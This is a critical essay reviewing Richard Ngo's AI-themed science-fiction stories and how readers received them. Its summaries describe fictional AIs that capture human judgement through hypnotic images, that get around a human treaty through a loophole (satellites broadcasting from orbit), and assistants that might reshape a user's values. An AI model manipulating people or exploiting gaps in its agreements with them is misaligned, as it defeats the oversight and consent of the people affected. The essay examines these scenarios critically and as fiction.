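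Ngo calls the ending of "The Gentle Romance" utopian, which suggests that he sees the man's change as growth rather than a loss of control. The title also suggests this. An older story, "The Gentle Seduction", inspired his, and he changed the seduction into a romance, which both sides want. His acknowledgements also name Richard Schwartz, the therapist who developed Internal Family Systems, which treats the mind as a family of parts. Much of the man's happiness comes from getting his fears and desires to cooperate, as the subagents do in coalitional agency.

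But the events would look much the same if the AIs had reshaped him to suit themselves. Nobody asks the man in the first scene what he thinks of the being he will become. Early on, the assistant promises that he will look back and love his current self, and in the last scene he does, but this proves little because a man whose values someone had replaced could feel the same love.

Ngo does give the man one real safeguard. The hivemind can't agree on whether to leave for the stars, so it temporarily splits up and lets each original member decide alone. The man is then free to leave the hivemind, but he immediately chooses not to, because after decades of company he finds his own mind unbearably lonely.

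The story also leaves out whoever runs the computers. The man's mind eventually fills hundreds of processors, and he never wonders who owns them, who could switch them off or who else can read what they hold. His assistants do well by the standard of fractal empowerment, since they make him far more capable. But a company or government that controlled the assistants could follow the same six steps and end up with his senses, thoughts and memories.

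### Research that serves the enemy

"Trojan Sky", which Ngo posted around March 2025, is a horror story about knowledge that destroys the people who acquire it. A boy grows up in a village surrounded by wasteland, where certain sights can overwrite a human mind. Snakes with hypnotic patterns on their skin turn people into "glitchers", who twitch, moan and can infect others through their gestures. The most important rule is never to look at the night sky.

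At thirteen, the boy stares at a snake for minutes and seems unharmed. His chief exiles him anyway. He finds another village, whose leader, called Shaman, also seems to be immune and is experimenting on captured glitchers to find a cure. The boy joins him and makes rapid progress with the glitchers' language. Then, in a moment of clarity, Shaman tells the boy that nobody is immune, that the two of them are a subtler kind of glitcher, and that their research will help create more. He begs the boy to kill him, and a moment later forgets saying it. The boy kills him, burns their notes and stabs himself. As he dies, he looks up at the stars for the first time and finds them beautiful.

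Ngo leaves plenty of clues. The other villagers avoid the boy, he starts to smell like the glitchers, and his best notes come from days he can hardly remember. But Ngo tells the story in the second person and gives "you" a good explanation for everything, such as that the villagers are frightened and ignorant, or that important work is tiring. Readers who accept these explanations make the same mistake as the boy.

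The story raises the question of how researchers could tell that an adversary had captured their judgement if all they noticed was that the work was going well. Ngo's 2026 accusation that people who set out to make AI safe ended up speeding it up is similar, though the story came first and he may not have had the comparison in mind. An important difference is that Shaman can't resist because something has rewritten his brain, whereas the researchers Ngo criticises faced pressure from money, status and fear, which people can resist.

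A second idea emerged in the comments, where one reader guessed that humans had once made a pact that stopped AIs from interfering with life on Earth, and that the AIs were getting around it by broadcasting from orbit. Ngo said this was almost exactly what he had intended. In his version, the "stars" are satellites that form one huge screen. The human negotiators had insisted that sunlight must still reach the Earth, but hadn't thought to ban visible satellites. A treaty with a much more intelligent party protects the weaker side only from what it can foresee, which is a harder problem than cheating because the AIs never break the agreement.

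Readers also argued about whether an image could hijack a brain. One pointed out that tiny changes to a picture can fool artificial neural networks, and that advertising and cults already manipulate people. Another replied that nobody has found such pictures for humans, and that any single image would probably affect people differently depending on who they were, where they stood and their mood. A third noted that cult members still behave like people with unusual priorities, unlike the story's shambling glitchers. Ngo admitted that his glitchers might be unrealistically incompetent, since an AI that had captured someone could keep them staring at the sky to receive better instructions.

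### A treaty between strangers

"Succession" dates from 2023, when Ngo was still at OpenAI. Its narrator is an AI probe that has crossed tens of millions of light-years to settle a new galaxy. It copies itself, takes planets apart for materials, draws energy from a star and launches millions more probes. Then it receives a message from aliens who are about to arrive in the same galaxy.

The aliens want to negotiate, but their probe will have to do its thinking on computers that the narrator has built and could rig. So the aliens send their own blueprints, which differ subtly from the narrator's usual designs and which they have presumably studied closely enough to detect almost any tampering. The narrator admits that it could get around this with enough time, but the aliens' schedule is too tight. Each side then gets exactly half of the computing power. They reach a provisional treaty, which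 both civilisations will check over hundreds of millions of years.

This is more specific than anything in Ngo's essays about how agents who don't trust each other could reach a fair deal. The essays rely heavily on integrity, but in "Succession", two civilisations with no reason to trust each other use inspection, a deadline and the threat of eventual discovery instead. This works partly because their technology is almost equal. Humans who gave blueprints to a far more capable AI could not be nearly as sure of spotting its changes.

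The two sides also agree to bring their values closer together. Each expects to fill a vast territory with beings who live well by its own standards, so a small adjustment by one side can matter a great deal to the other. They begin by ruling out what each finds most abhorrent in the other's culture.

The probe doesn't mind when its goals change. Before the aliens arrive, it installs an upgrade that reorganises its motives around preparing for the meeting, and later versions take over work it can no longer do. In their 2022 paper, Ngo and his co-authors expected an AI with long-term goals to resist this kind of change. The story shows what successful alignment might look like, but Ngo doesn't explain how the probe's makers achieved it.

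One reader disliked the whole vision and compared the story to a meeting between two AIs that each want to turn the universe into paperclips. The reader saw filling galaxies with ever more minds as expansion for its own sake, and would rather have left the stars alone. Others replied that the minds' lives were the point of the expansion, and that anyone who holds back leaves the territory to someone who may put it to worse use. The first reader suggested taking only enough to stop anyone from taking everything. The essays mostly deal with who should hold power and hardly discuss how much a civilisation should want.

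### How a good story can mislead

The comments on "Succession" also show how a plot can influence an argument. The probe builds a giant telescope to download software that was too heavy to carry. A reader objected that a gram of DNA can store about a billion terabytes, so the probe could have carried the software. Ngo calculated that every extra gram would require 100 million kilograms of antimatter fuel, counting the probes lost on the way, but decided that this was a small share of the total and that the telescope was probably a mistake. He wasn't sure how to remove it, because the probe needs it to detect the aliens. Then another reader suggested that the telescope could receive better strategies discovered after launch, and Ngo declared this the official explanation.

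Ngo started with the conclusion and then found a reason for it, which is a sensible way to repair a story but a bad way to make a forecast. Readers who see only the repaired version can't tell which details follow from the physics and which are there to make the plot work.

A detailed story also becomes less likely with every event it includes. Five things in "The Gentle Romance" have to go right:

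- AI assistants serve their users faithfully.
- A model can predict what someone would think after longer reflection.
- Implants can safely write memories into a brain.
- A person can survive leaving their body.
- Hiveminds let their members go.

If each has a probability of 70% and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

So the future in the story has about a 17% chance of happening, although each part of it is more likely than not. The steps may well be connected, because an AI good enough to achieve one might help with the rest. If the first success raised the chance of each of the others to 90%, the whole future would have about a 46% chance. That is still well below the 70% that a reader might give the whole story after judging any single scene.

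People often make the opposite judgement. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking two groups of professional forecasters for estimates. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario was only one way the first could come true. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to picture.

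Labelling a story as fiction may do little to stop readers from believing its scenario. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The students who became most absorbed in the story tended to hold beliefs that matched it, though this may partly reflect the kind of person who gets absorbed easily. Whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

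Two of Ngo's readers are examples. One commenter on "Trojan Sky" began by doubting that images could control people, changed their mind before finishing the comment, and wondered whether to cut off all contact with AIs until someone could certify one as well-meaning. They at first refused to explain how such an attack might work, in case the explanation was dangerous, but explained it after others objected. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* says the book doesn't make literal predictions. But the review also says that "of course" people will fork and merge their minds and have most of their experiences in simulations, and it recommends the book for shaping readers' expectations of the next few decades. The reviewer held these views before he read Ngo, so the stories may have strengthened his confidence without giving him any new evidence.

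The best defence of the stories is that they help people notice possibilities, which they can then assess in other ways. Ngo seems to use scenarios this way himself. When a reader sketched a future in which robots revolt and forcibly upload everyone, Ngo replied that he didn't know whether it was plausible, but that it made him want to write similar scenarios that were. A treaty negotiator who has read "Trojan Sky" might remember to ask about satellites, even without believing in the story's hypnotic snakes. Fiction could be especially useful for slow changes, which rarely make exciting films. Another author on LessWrong has complained that the few realistic stories about AI disasters there tend to describe sudden takeovers.

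"The Gentle Romance" would be a better guide to strategy if Ngo had paired it with a version in which the same man takes the same steps but the company behind his assistant wants something from him. Readers could then look for the first point where he might have noticed the difference.

### What readers made of the book

The collection has had few reviews, and they disagree. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, compared it to the classic anthologies he grew up with. He wrote in Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book* that it had given him more insights per page than any other book he had read in a long while. The blogger Deane Barker tried the book on Kelly's recommendation but "just didn't get it". He thought Ngo came across more as an industry analyst than a typical novelist, and felt bad that he understood almost none of the stories.

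*The Gentle Romance Book Review* gave Ngo's book four out of five. The reviewer, who had received a free early copy, particularly enjoyed the engineering in "Succession" and in "Tinker", where an AI develops computer chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes. He also praised the calculations for being correct. He found "Trojan Sky" slow, and thought the opening story, "From the Archives", was confusing and spent too long setting up a world that soon ended. The praise on the bookseller's page comes from John Schulman, described there as the creator of ChatGPT. He was Ngo's colleague at OpenAI, so his opinion is hardly independent.

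Ngo may not write many more stories in this form. In his *Book Announcement*, he says he has a few left to finish, including his most ambitious so far, but he suspects that static text will soon stop being the best way to tell stories and wants to work out what will replace it. One LessWrong reader had already suggested turning his stories into videos with AI-generated images, because their uncanny look would suit the material and show viewers how fast the technology was moving. Another warned that some of the people he most needed to reach would stop watching as soon as they recognised the images as AI-generated.
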